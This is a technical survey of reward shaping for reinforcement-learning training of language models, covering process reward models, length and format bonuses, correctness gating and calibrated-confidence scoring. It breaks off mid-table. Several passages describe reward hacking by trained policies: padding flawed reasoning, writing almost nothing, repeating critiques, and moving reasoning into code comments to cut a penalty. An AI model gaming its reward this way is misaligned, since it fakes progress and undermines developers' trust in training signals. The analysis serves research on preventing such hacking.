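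In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using only step scores. Rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. Such a small model would probably have solved few of these problems anyway, so the main evidence of hacking is that the reward came close to its maximum without accuracy improving. When the reward was the last step's score from a scorer called Skywork, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. When it was the lowest step score from a scorer in the Qwen family, the policy avoided mistakes by writing almost nothing. The two scorers also differ in other ways, but the second result fits what happened with PURE.

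### Subtracting the mean score

None of these methods claims to leave the best policy unchanged. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, make that claim for two others. They adapted the first from generalized reward matching (GRM), a way of paying a shaping reward and deducting it again later in the episode. For a response with $n$ steps and step scores $F_1, \dots, F_n$, they subtract the mean score $\bar F$ from each one:

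$$F'_t = F_t - \bar F.$$

Within each response, the adjusted step scores add up to zero, so without discounting the total reward equals the correctness reward. Adding steps can't raise that total, and the best policies stay the same. But if the training program gives each response a single score, the step scores have no effect. They can influence learning only when training assigns credit to individual steps, and the result about total reward doesn't cover that influence.

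The credit that step $t$ gets from the adjusted scores is the sum from that step onwards, which simplifies to

$$\sum_{i=t}^{n} \bigl(F_i - \bar F\bigr) = (t-1)\bigl(\bar F - \bar F_{<t}\bigr),$$

where $\bar F_{<t}$ is the mean score of the steps before $t$. For the first step, this is zero. For later steps, it depends on $\bar F$, which includes the scores of step $t$ and everything after it. The model can therefore increase its credit by choosing a continuation that the scorer likes.

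Suppose a model has written five steps that each scored 0.5 and needs five more to finish. It can continue with a clumsy but correct derivation or a polished but wrong one.

| Continuation | Correctness reward | Scores of steps 6–10 | Mean of all ten | Added reward for whole response | Credit from step 6, including correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy but correct | 1 | 0 each | 0.25 | 0 | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 |
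| Polished but wrong | 0 | 1 each | 0.75 | 0 | 0 + 1.25 = 1.25 |

The total reward is correct, with 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. But from step 6 onwards, the wrong continuation gets more credit than the right one, so the updates favour it where the model chooses between them.

The original proof of GRM, in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), excluded this case. It required the program to deduct each shaping reward exactly once, and never before the agent had earned it. It also required that the shaping's total effect from each step onward not depend on the action the agent is about to take. Subtracting the mean spreads the deduction for each score evenly over the response, so part of the deduction for a late step falls on earlier steps, before the agent has earned that score. The 2026 paper says it drops one of the conditions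 about future actions, and presents this as making the method more general.

The same timing problem affects Delta and has undermined an earlier guarantee. According to the 2024 paper, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any reward into a potential-based one, but other researchers later proved that it protected only the first action of an episode. Mean subtraction likewise gives the right credit to the first step but not necessarily to later ones.

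A version that meets the original conditions rewards each step with its unmodified score and deducts the total of the scores at the last step. The credit from step $t$ then falls by the sum of the earlier scores, which the choice of step $t$ can't affect. In the example, both continuations would have 2.5 deducted, and the correct one would stay ahead by 1. But the shaping is then just a baseline, which doesn't change the average update. If developers credit each step with all the later rewards and subtract the mean, any systematic effect of the scores on learning comes from the part the guarantee doesn't cover.

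### Correcting the totals

The second method adapts ADOPS, which Forbes and colleagues introduced for games and which changes a bonus only where it would make a worse action look best. The language-model version uses completed responses instead of a critic's estimates. It compares each response's total step score with $U^*$, the highest total among correct responses (or zero, if that is higher). It raises the totals of correct responses to $U^*$ and, where necessary, lowers those of wrong responses to $1 + U^* - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. Correct responses also earn 1 for the answer, so their total reward is always higher than that of wrong ones.

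Suppose the model writes four responses to a prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

| Response | Correctness reward | Total step score | Correction | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Correct, short | 1 | 3 | +2 | 6 |
| Wrong, padded | 0 | 8 | −2.01 | 5.99 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With or without step scores, the correct responses tie for the highest reward, so the best policy for this prompt is to answer correctly. But adding step scores narrows the gap between the correct responses and the padded wrong answer from 1 to 0.01. If GRPO uses these final rewards, the padded wrong answer gets an advantage of about 0.57 and each correct one about 0.58, compared with −1 and 1 under the correctness reward alone. The update therefore makes the padded wrong answer more likely, even though the method has kept the best policy the same.

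The guarantee also requires the model to be able to answer correctly every time. If it can answer correctly at most 90% of the time and otherwise writes the short wrong response, its best average reward is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6, less than the 5.99 it would earn by always writing the padded wrong answer. Potential-based shaping doesn't have this weakness, because it preserves the gaps between policies' average rewards.

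### An audit of existing step scores

Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 responses to 5,750 questions from many subjects. Each step is labeled 1 for good or −1 for poor, and each response is marked correct or wrong. For each question, they found the response with the highest combined reward from steps and correctness. They counted a wrong response as a false positive if it had the highest reward, and a correct response as a false negative if its reward was lower than the highest. The table gives both as percentages of all responses.

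| Reward | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels added up | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| GRM with the mean subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted ADOPS | 0% | 0% |

When the step labels were simply added up, only 10.6% of responses had the highest reward for their question, and about three in ten of those were wrong. The 44.8% figure for false negatives overstates the problem because it includes correct answers that scored below longer correct answers, as well as those that scored below wrong ones. All correct answers to a question tie under the correctness reward, but adding step labels breaks most of those ties because solutions differ in how many good steps they have.

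Many of the false positives in Delta's 13.5% probably come from questions that had no correct response in the data. Delta's total is the label of the first step plus 1 for a correct answer, so a correct response earns 2 if it starts well and 0 if it starts badly, and a wrong one earns 1 or −1. A wrong response can therefore beat the correct ones only if every correct response starts badly, which would make each of them a false negative. False negatives are only 0.6%, so this is probably rare. When a question has no correct response, every wrong response with a good first step ties for the highest reward. The figures confirm that Delta can change which responses are best, but they don't show that wrong answers beat correct ones more often under Delta than when the labels are added up.

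The zeros for the two new methods follow from how the methods are built. Subtracting the mean makes every total equal to the correctness reward, and ADOPS moves the totals until correct answers have the highest ones. Forbes and colleagues trained no model, so these results check the arithmetic but not the effect on learning. The audit also compares only total rewards, so it can't detect the problem with credit for individual steps or show how small the gaps have become under ADOPS.

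### Step scores in training runs from 2026

At least one developer has used step rewards in a large training run. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes training agents on tasks of up to 192,000 tokens and thousands of actions. The reward for each step is

$$r_t = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{process}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{speed}} + r_t^{\text{perf}},$$

where the last term measures performance on the task and the speed term rewards finishing sooner. The process term penalises mixing languages and malformed tool calls, and rewards well-structured reasoning. Each step gets credit for all the rewards from that point onwards. MiniMax says that this greatly improves the assignment of credit, but its account of the reward design gives no values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and no comparison with training without the process term.

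The penalties target specific faults that a program can probably detect reliably, so they may be safer than a learned judgement of whether a step is correct. A positive reward for good structure is riskier in trajectories this long. If it added 0.001 per action, an agent would collect an extra reward of 1 over 1,000 actions, though the speed term would discourage it from prolonging the task. MiniMax also subtracts a baseline computed over the whole trajectory. If that baseline includes rewards from later steps of the same trajectory, the usual proof that baselines are harmless doesn't apply, for the same reason that subtracting the mean score can distort credit.

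Smaller studies from the same year report step rewards that worked against the final goal. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was trained to judge responses and rewarded when its critiques matched those written by people. When the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, it wrote too many critiques. When the measure also took precision into account, the model repeated identical critiques late in training. Its responses became very long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The developers then instructed the program that compared critiques to check for repetition first.

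*RLVP* (2026), a paper on training agents, concludes that most learned step rewards are fragile under optimization. It argues that any benefit depends on whether the policy can reach the rewarded behaviour and whether the optimizer bounds its updates.

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of video-editing agents, a judge rewarded steps such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on progress. When the weight on these process rewards was fixed, they kept rising after the 30th update while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, so that later training used only the outcome reward, reduced the problem. The agent also reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than it had under the fixed weight, even though it was no longer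 rewarded for doing so.

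## Adding rewards for brevity and format

Developers who add a reward for short or well-formatted answers have to decide whether to give it to all such answers or only to correct ones. Giving it only to correct answers, a form of gating, ensures that no wrong answer scores higher than a correct one. The model can still trade accuracy for more of the bonus, and some gated training runs have lost more accuracy than the bonus could make up for.

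### What a correctness gate guarantees

Suppose a correct answer has a base reward $R$ of 1, a wrong answer has a base reward of 0, and the bonus $F$ lies between 0 and $b$. The gated reward, $R(1 + F)$, is 0 for a wrong answer and between 1 and $1 + b$ for a correct one, so every correct answer outranks every wrong one, however large the bonus. The ungated reward, $R + F$, can be as high as $b$ for a wrong answer, so it guarantees this ranking only if $b$ is below 1.

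A gated penalty has to stay small too. If correct answers can lose up to $c$ for being long, the longest earn $1 - c$ and wrong answers earn 0, so at $c = 1$ the longest correct answers earn no more than wrong ones.

For a small bonus, the gate makes more difference to policies than to single responses. Let $p^*$ be the highest accuracy the model can achieve. The policy that achieves it earns at least $p^*$ under the gated reward, because the bonus is never negative. A policy with accuracy $p$ earns at most $p(1 + b)$. The best policy under the gated reward must therefore satisfy

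$$p(1+b) \ge p^*, \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge \frac{p^*}{1+b}.$$

Without the gate, a policy with accuracy $p$ can earn up to $p + b$, so the same argument guarantees only $p \ge p^* - b$. The table gives both lower bounds for a bonus of up to 0.3.

| Best achievable accuracy | Floor without the gate | Floor with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 |

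Restricting the brevity bonus to correct answers therefore matters most on hard problems. If a long attempt succeeds 20% of the time, a bonus of 0.3 for any short answer gives a short wrong answer a higher expected reward than the long attempt.

Even with the gate, a maximum bonus of 0.3 can lead a model to lose about 23% of its accuracy. Suppose one style is correct 90% of the time but too long to earn any bonus, and a terse style is correct 70% of the time and always earns the full bonus when correct. The terse style's average reward is 0.70 × 1.3 = 0.91, slightly more than the longer style's 0.90. If even the longest correct answers earn a bonus of at least $a$, the accuracy floor rises to $p^*(1+a)/(1+b)$, where $p^*$ is the best achievable accuracy and $b$ is the maximum bonus. For a gated penalty of up to $c$, the floor is $p^*(1-c)$.

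*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that training accuracy at first fell while total reward rose under a method that favours correct answers that are shorter than others in their group.

### Training with a length bonus

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested whether a length term on wrong answers makes training unstable. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, for 1,200 steps with groups of 16 responses. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward was

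$$r = c + 0.3\,c\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right) - \beta\,(1-c)\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right),$$

plus 1 for correct formatting. Here $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $L$ is the limit of 8,192, and $\beta$ is the weight of the length term on wrong answers. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gates the length term on correctness.

Before training, the model solved 88.8% of the problems in the MATH-500 test set, using 5,553 tokens on average. The table gives accuracy and mean tokens during training.

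| Step | $\beta = 0$, first seed | $\beta = 0$, second seed | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

All three runs that applied the length term to wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the two that applied it only to correct answers. The other cut tokens by 59% and lost 4.4 percentage points of accuracy on MATH-500, but its accuracy fell much more on harder tests. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it fell from 55.3% to 33.2%. A developer who checked only MATH-500 would have missed most of the damage. Training on correctness and format alone cut tokens by 26% and kept accuracy at 88.8%.

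Lee and colleagues conclude that the length term on wrong answers was the main cause of collapse. Across all the methods they tested, they count collapses in all eight cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers and in one of the six cases without one. The six include training without any length reward. The eight must include GRPO-LEAD, even though its printed formula gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length.

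The runs in the table don't settle the question either. The collapsed gated run and the run with $\beta = 0.01$ followed almost the same path. If half of all runs with the 0.3 bonus collapsed regardless of $\beta$, three out of three would collapse one time in eight.

### Problems with the explanation

The analysis assumes that longer wrong answers receive lower rewards, but the printed formula gives them higher ones. With $\beta = 0.10$, a wrong answer with 1,000 reasoning tokens loses about 0.088, and one with 7,000 loses about 0.015. If the training program used this formula, the term encouraged longer wrong answers and can't have caused the steady pressure towards brevity that the paper describes. Accuracy also began to collapse later with larger values of $\beta$, at step 600 with 0.01, step 800 with 0.05 and step 1,000 with 0.10, as one would expect if the term slowed the shortening.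 However, there is only one run at each value.

One of the other methods does penalise wrong answers for length, because it subtracts $0.3\,\ell/L$ from the reward for every response. It ended at 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens. That result is better evidence against penalising long wrong answers, but the penalty on correct answers may also have contributed to it.

In the second part of their explanation, Lee and colleagues argue that when every answer in a group is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge. But no advantage in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about 3.87 for a group of 16. In a group of two, as in the slide-making study, the advantages stay at 1 and −1 as the lengths converge, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the difference in reward.

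A tiny length term can determine the whole update. Suppose four wrong answers have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. With no length term, their advantages are all zero. With a penalty proportional to length, their advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the update trains the model to give shorter wrong answers. The advantages are the same whether the penalty's weight is 0.3 or 0.001, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the weight.

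### When every answer is correct

A gated bonus has the same effect in groups where every answer is correct, which are common on easy problems. If a model solved every problem 88.8% of the time, all 16 answers would be correct in about 15% of groups, and the share would be higher if difficulty varied around that average. Lee and colleagues calculate that a problem the model solves 20% of the time produces 16 wrong answers in only 2.8% of groups. The bonus on correct answers, which all five runs in the table shared, may therefore have caused much of the shortening.

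The collapsed gated run ended with a worse policy than the surviving run, even under its own reward. On the test problems, its 59.6% accuracy could earn at most 0.596 × 1.3, or about 0.77, for correctness and brevity together, while the surviving run earned at least 0.84 for correctness alone. The collapsed model was stuck in a poor policy, like the slide-making agent that kept calling its review tool.

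Another experiment shows that even a small weight can do this. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared several length rewards after 800 training steps. Plain GRPO scored 87.2% on MATH-500. With a gated penalty on correct answers that were long for their group, the score was 76.0% at a weight of 0.01 and 60.5% at 0.2. Both scores are below the corresponding floors of about 86% and 70%, so a changed best policy alone can't explain either one. Scores on AIME, which is much harder, stayed at about 41%. This would make sense if most of the pressure came from easy problems, where all the answers in a group tend to be correct.

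*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) identifies a different effect, in groups with both correct and wrong answers. Suppose correct answers earn $1 - \gamma\ell$, wrong ones earn 0, and $n$ of the $G$ answers are correct, with mean length $\bar\ell$. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a correct answer is

$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(\ell - \frac{n}{G}\,\bar\ell\right).$$

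The formula compares each correct answer's length with only a fraction of the average length of correct answers. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and average 2,000 tokens, it compares each correct answer with 500 tokens. This weakens the incentive to answer correctly but doesn't change how correct answers compare with one another. When the correct answers have equal lengths, dividing by the standard deviation removes this weakening entirely.

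### Limiting the pressure

*FrogNano* (2026) describes a coding agent with 4 billion parameters, trained without the uniform groups. A successful attempt of $n$ tokens earns 1 if it stays within an allowance of $N$ tokens, and $1 - \alpha\ln(n/N)$ if it is longer. The training program discards every group whose task rewards are all equal before the length penalty, so length can affect an update only when attempts in the group also differ in task success. Another option is to skip the division by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does.

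Lee and colleagues' own method, ACOER, gives the brevity bonus only to correct answers and adjusts it during training. The bonus weight starts at 0.02, rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds up, and falls by 5% when a moving average of accuracy has dropped by 2 percentage points or more over 100 steps. The method measures length against a budget set at 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens.

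ACOER scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before training. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale but stayed at 55.3% on OlympiadBench. The accuracy check is probably the more useful of the two adjustments. At a given bonus weight, a shrinking budget raises the reward for each saved token, and so the pressure to be brief. Lee and colleagues tested only one size of model and acknowledge that they ran too few seeds to estimate how often training collapses.

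They also report that the share of groups with identical rewards can serve as a warning sign. In collapsing runs, it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 35%.

### Keeping answers from getting too short

Some developers have the opposite problem. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, trained models to answer questions about images and found that responses shrank even without a brevity reward, often at the cost of correctness. They added a penalty for any wrong answer shorter than the shortest correct answer in its group:

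$$-\min\bigl(\max(\ell_{\min} - \ell,\, 0),\, P\bigr),$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ is the length of that correct answer and $P$ caps the penalty. The penalty kept response length stable in training. A length term on wrong answers doesn't always cause collapse, then, and its direction matters.

As a further safeguard, this term stops rewarding length once a wrong answer is as long as the shortest correct one. The formula requires at least one correct answer, so it can't rank answers by length when the whole group is wrong. Gulhane and Indurthi also subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps small penalties small.

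Correct answers always keep their full reward, so the penalty can't change which answers rank highest. By the same reasoning as before, the best policy has an accuracy of at least $p^* - (1-p^*)P$. With $p^* = 0.90$ and $P = 0.3$, this lower bound is 0.87, compared with 0.69 for a gated brevity bonus of the same size.

Adding the penalty to rewards for correctness and format had mixed effects on accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter model scored higher on two of five benchmarks and lower on three. Its score rose from 41.88 to 44.52 on MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematics problems with diagrams, but fell from 25.92 to 24.08 on MATH-Vision, a similar test. Its average across the five stayed at 43.1. Gulhane and Indurthi averaged each score over three training runs, so these changes are less likely to come from one unusual run.

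Rewarding longer reasoning directly can fail badly. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning shrank sharply after about 70 training steps as it began to guess. The developers added a bonus that rose with length, and the model filled its context with repetitive nonsense. Under a revised version, it wrote coherent but useless filler and then guessed. The developers finally gave the bonus only for correct answers. This removes the reward for a long wrong answer, but a model that guesses correctly half the time can still receive the bonus for filler on half its answers.

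In one set of experiments in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing with plain GRPO. They grew without limit with a reward for good reasoning steps but no length penalty. Using the reward and the penalty together kept their length stable.

### Rewarding variety

Hu, Zhang and colleagues introduced DIVER in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025). The method gives a response a bonus for differing from the others in its group. One version measures differences in wording, and another measures the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response. The researchers tested a gate on the bonus by changing which answers could earn it.

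DIVER caps the bonus, gives it only for correct answers and reduces its weight during training. When Hu and colleagues gave it for all answers or only for wrong ones, responses became extremely long and test scores fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. The penalty did not address the underlying problem, which was that the bonus rewarded unusual wrong answers. Limiting the bonus to correct answers removed that reward.

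With the gate, DIVER using both measures averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, while GRPO with a setting that encourages exploration averaged 40.7%. For a weight $\lambda$ and a cap $\sigma$, the accuracy floor is $p^*/(1 + \lambda\sigma)$, which approaches $p^*$ as the weight falls.

Hu and colleagues also claim that potential-based shaping makes the bonus safe. But their shaping rewards add up to the discounted diversity score of the finished response, so the final potential is not zero. The proofs for the Thinking Reward Model and MeRLa contain the same error. A response's diversity score also depends on which other responses the program sampled, so the same text can get different scores. The experiments support using the gate, but they don't support the theorem.

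### Penalties for format and skipped reasoning

A format penalty can be ungated and still leave correct answers ahead. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained models with 3 billion parameters to answer medical exam questions. A correct answer in the right format earned 1, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0, and a wrong answer in the wrong format earned −1. They added two penalties that applied whether or not the answer was correct:

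- A penalty of up to 0.5 for stating the answer in the reasoning section without reasoning. The program compared that section with phrases such as "the correct answer is" and penalised it if the meaning was too similar.
- A fixed penalty, with a weight of 0.3, for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

If the fixed penalty is 1 before weighting, a correct answer that incurs both penalties still earns at least 0.2, more than a wrong answer that incurs neither. Over many questions, though, avoiding the larger penalty can raise the average reward by as much as a gain of 50 percentage points in accuracy would. The models answered only about 40% of the questions correctly, so the reward did little to prevent them from sacrificing accuracy to avoid that penalty.

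The results differed by model. The violation rate is the share of responses that broke either rule.

| Model and test | Accuracy without the penalties | Accuracy with them | Violations without the penalties | Violations with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, same exam | 34% | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, other health questions | 19% | 19% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, same exam | 41% | 42% | 11% | 6% |
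| Llama-3.2-3B, other health questions | 20% | 15% | 32% | 36% |

Tarek and Beheshti measured violations with the same detectors they used for the penalties, so a model could improve its score by avoiding the listed phrases without reasoning any better. In a survey, people preferred the new Llama model's responses to the original model's, but the survey didn't include responses from a model trained without the penalties. The study is also small, with 1,000 training questions and 200 test questions per dataset.

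*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a gated style penalty that also relies on particular words. The developers wanted a model that answers without visible deliberation, so they reduced the reward for correct answers containing words such as "wait" and "hmm". On mathematics problems, the average number of these words per response fell from 7.3 to 0.6. The rate per 1,000 characters fell proportionally less, from 0.75 to 0.21, because responses also became shorter.

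### Partial correctness

The gate's guarantee relies on answers being either right or wrong. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent with a reward based on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. The reward also included a bonus for basing answers on retrieved text and penalties for excess, repeated or malformed searches. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The size of the drop is uncertain because many of the project's early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset.

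Verma then multiplied the total of the extra terms, $A$, by a gate that opens gradually:

$$r = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,A, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The gate is 0 for an answer with no overlap, about 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 at an F1 of 1. Verma reports that this stopped the hacking, and that training without the gate did not collapse but did worse. A worse answer can still earn more than a better one. An answer with an F1 of 0.5 and $A = 0.4$ earns about 0.62, more than one with an F1 of 0.6 and $A = 0$. The gate also gives almost no guidance on tasks where nearly every answer scores zero, so Verma recommends starting those with worked examples, partial credit or easier tasks.

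Li and colleagues handle partial scores by multiplying the base reward by a factor that falls with length:

$$r = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length. This scored 88.7% on MATH-500 with 2,405 tokens, compared with 87.2% and 5,788 tokens for plain GRPO. Li and colleagues found that adding an ungated length term instead lowered task reward at every weight they tried. For right-or-wrong rewards, their formula is simply another gated penalty, so its advantage over the gated method that fell to 60.5% must come from its shape and strength. They choose $\alpha$ so that typical high-quality answers keep a positive advantage.

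Multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks with length works only if the scores are non-negative. If a reward model gives two bad responses −2 each, the longer one gets the smaller factor and therefore the less negative reward, so the method favours length.

### Length penalties in recent agents and larger models

Several developers in 2026 restrict length penalties further than a simple gate does. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) applies its penalty only to correct answers, and only on questions the model already solves often. With the penalty, responses are much shorter and the reward curve is similar to the one without it.

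*Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains agents to judge code, penalises a long attempt only if its reward is at least 0.9 and at least a quarter of its group shares the top reward. These conditions protect rare successes on difficult problems. In a comparison run that applied a penalty continuously, the median response fell from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens and the median number of turns from 10 to 7, but the agent's success rate also fell, from 62.3% to 59.1%.

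Some developers also penalise wrong answers for length. *ERR+* (2026) penalises wrong answers that are longer than their group's average. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) applies its full penalty to wrong answers, but only near the maximum length, and reduces the penalty for correct answers on harder problems. An ungated penalty can also work on a simple task. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) subtracted up to 0.5 from the reward, in proportion to length, when training a 7-billion-parameter model on a yes-or-no task about stories. It found a surprisingly good balance between accuracy and length, but suggests this would be harder to achieve in long-form writing.

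*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines a linear length penalty with a setting for how much effort the user wants. The developers vary this setting during training so that the model learns to match its token use to the requested effort. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on a software benchmark kept improving over a wider range of token budgets than before, so in this case training for brevity did not stop the model from using a larger budget well.

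For the effort penalty on Cursor's coding agent, which is built on the very large open model Kimi K2.5, *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the formula

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $x$ is a weighted sum of tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the curve. If $q$ is above 1, the penalty can never exceed $1/(k(q-1))$, so developers can keep it below the reward for success. If $q$ is below 1, it has no limit. Cursor found that the agent learned to make several tool calls at once, a real gain in efficiency. But the formula can give different weights to reasoning tokens and to tokens in tool calls. If tool-call tokens cost less, the agent can reduce its penalty by moving its reasoning into code comments. That may be why Cursor's agent did so, though Cursor doesn't give a cause.

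## Adding rewards for honest confidence

Developers can score a model's stated confidence on both correct and wrong answers without giving it an incentive to answer wrongly. They add a penalty for the gap between the stated confidence and the result. With a suitable penalty, the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being correct. The proof of this doesn't use potentials. A correctness gate, which would apply the penalty only to correct answers, would defeat its purpose because overconfidence does harm when the answer is wrong.

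### Why a correctness reward favours guessing

If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being correct scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine grade answers simply as right or wrong.

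Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $k$ and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns $p - k(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

The break-even point is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. If abstaining earns $a$, the break-even point for a penalty of $k$ is $(k+a)/(1+k)$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for abstaining is an effective way to trade accuracy against false answers.

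### Proper scoring rules

A penalty for wrong answers trains a model to estimate only whether its chance of being correct is above one threshold. To get the probability itself, developers can ask the model for a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 and score it. A scoring rule is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

Some natural choices are not proper. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose the penalty is the distance between $q$ and $c$. A model that is correct 70% of the time pays 0.42 on average if it states 0.7, but only 0.3 if it states 1. Squaring the distance, which gives the Brier score, solves this. The expected penalty is then

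$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $q = p$. In the example, stating 0.7 costs 0.21 and stating 1 costs 0.3.

On its own, this penalty rewards deliberate failure, because a surely wrong answer with a confidence of 0 costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine it with the correctness reward in a method called RLCR:

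$$r = c - (q-c)^2.$$

The expected reward is $p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$. With honest confidence ($q = p$), this is $p^2$, so an answer that is more likely to be correct always earns more on average. Even an answer with a 20% chance of being correct earns 0.04 on average, compared with 0 for a deliberate error.

If a model can give any answer with any confidence, every policy that is best under the combined reward is also best for correctness. This is not policy invariance, because the correctness reward alone ignores stated confidence, so a policy can be best for correctness without being best under the combined reward.

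### Penalties that make failure pay

The logarithmic score is also proper. It adds $\ln q$ to the reward for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ to the reward for a wrong one, both of which are zero or negative. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.2$, the expected reward is 0.2 − 0.322 − 0.179, or about −0.30. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, which is more than an honest attempt earns whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. Doubling the squared penalty causes the same problem when $p$ is below 0.5.

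| Chance of being correct | Squared penalty | Squared penalty, doubled | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test. Let $f(q)$ be the total reward for a correct answer with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the total for a wrong one. If the confidence score is proper, the expected reward for an honest answer changes with accuracy $p$ at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$. This gap never shrinks as confidence rises, so developers only need to check it near zero confidence, where a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The squared penalty just passes, because both earn 0 there. Doubling the penalty makes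 it fail, because a correct answer then earns −1 and a wrong one 0.

With the logarithmic penalty, the reward for a correct answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no fixed correctness reward is large enough. Developers can still use this penalty if they set a minimum stated confidence. At a weight of about 0.19, the guarantee holds for confidences above 1/203.

### Training with the squared penalty

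Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for each answer. They ran a second experiment on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy and then calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The last column averages results on datasets outside the training task.

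| Training data and reward | Same task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.46 |
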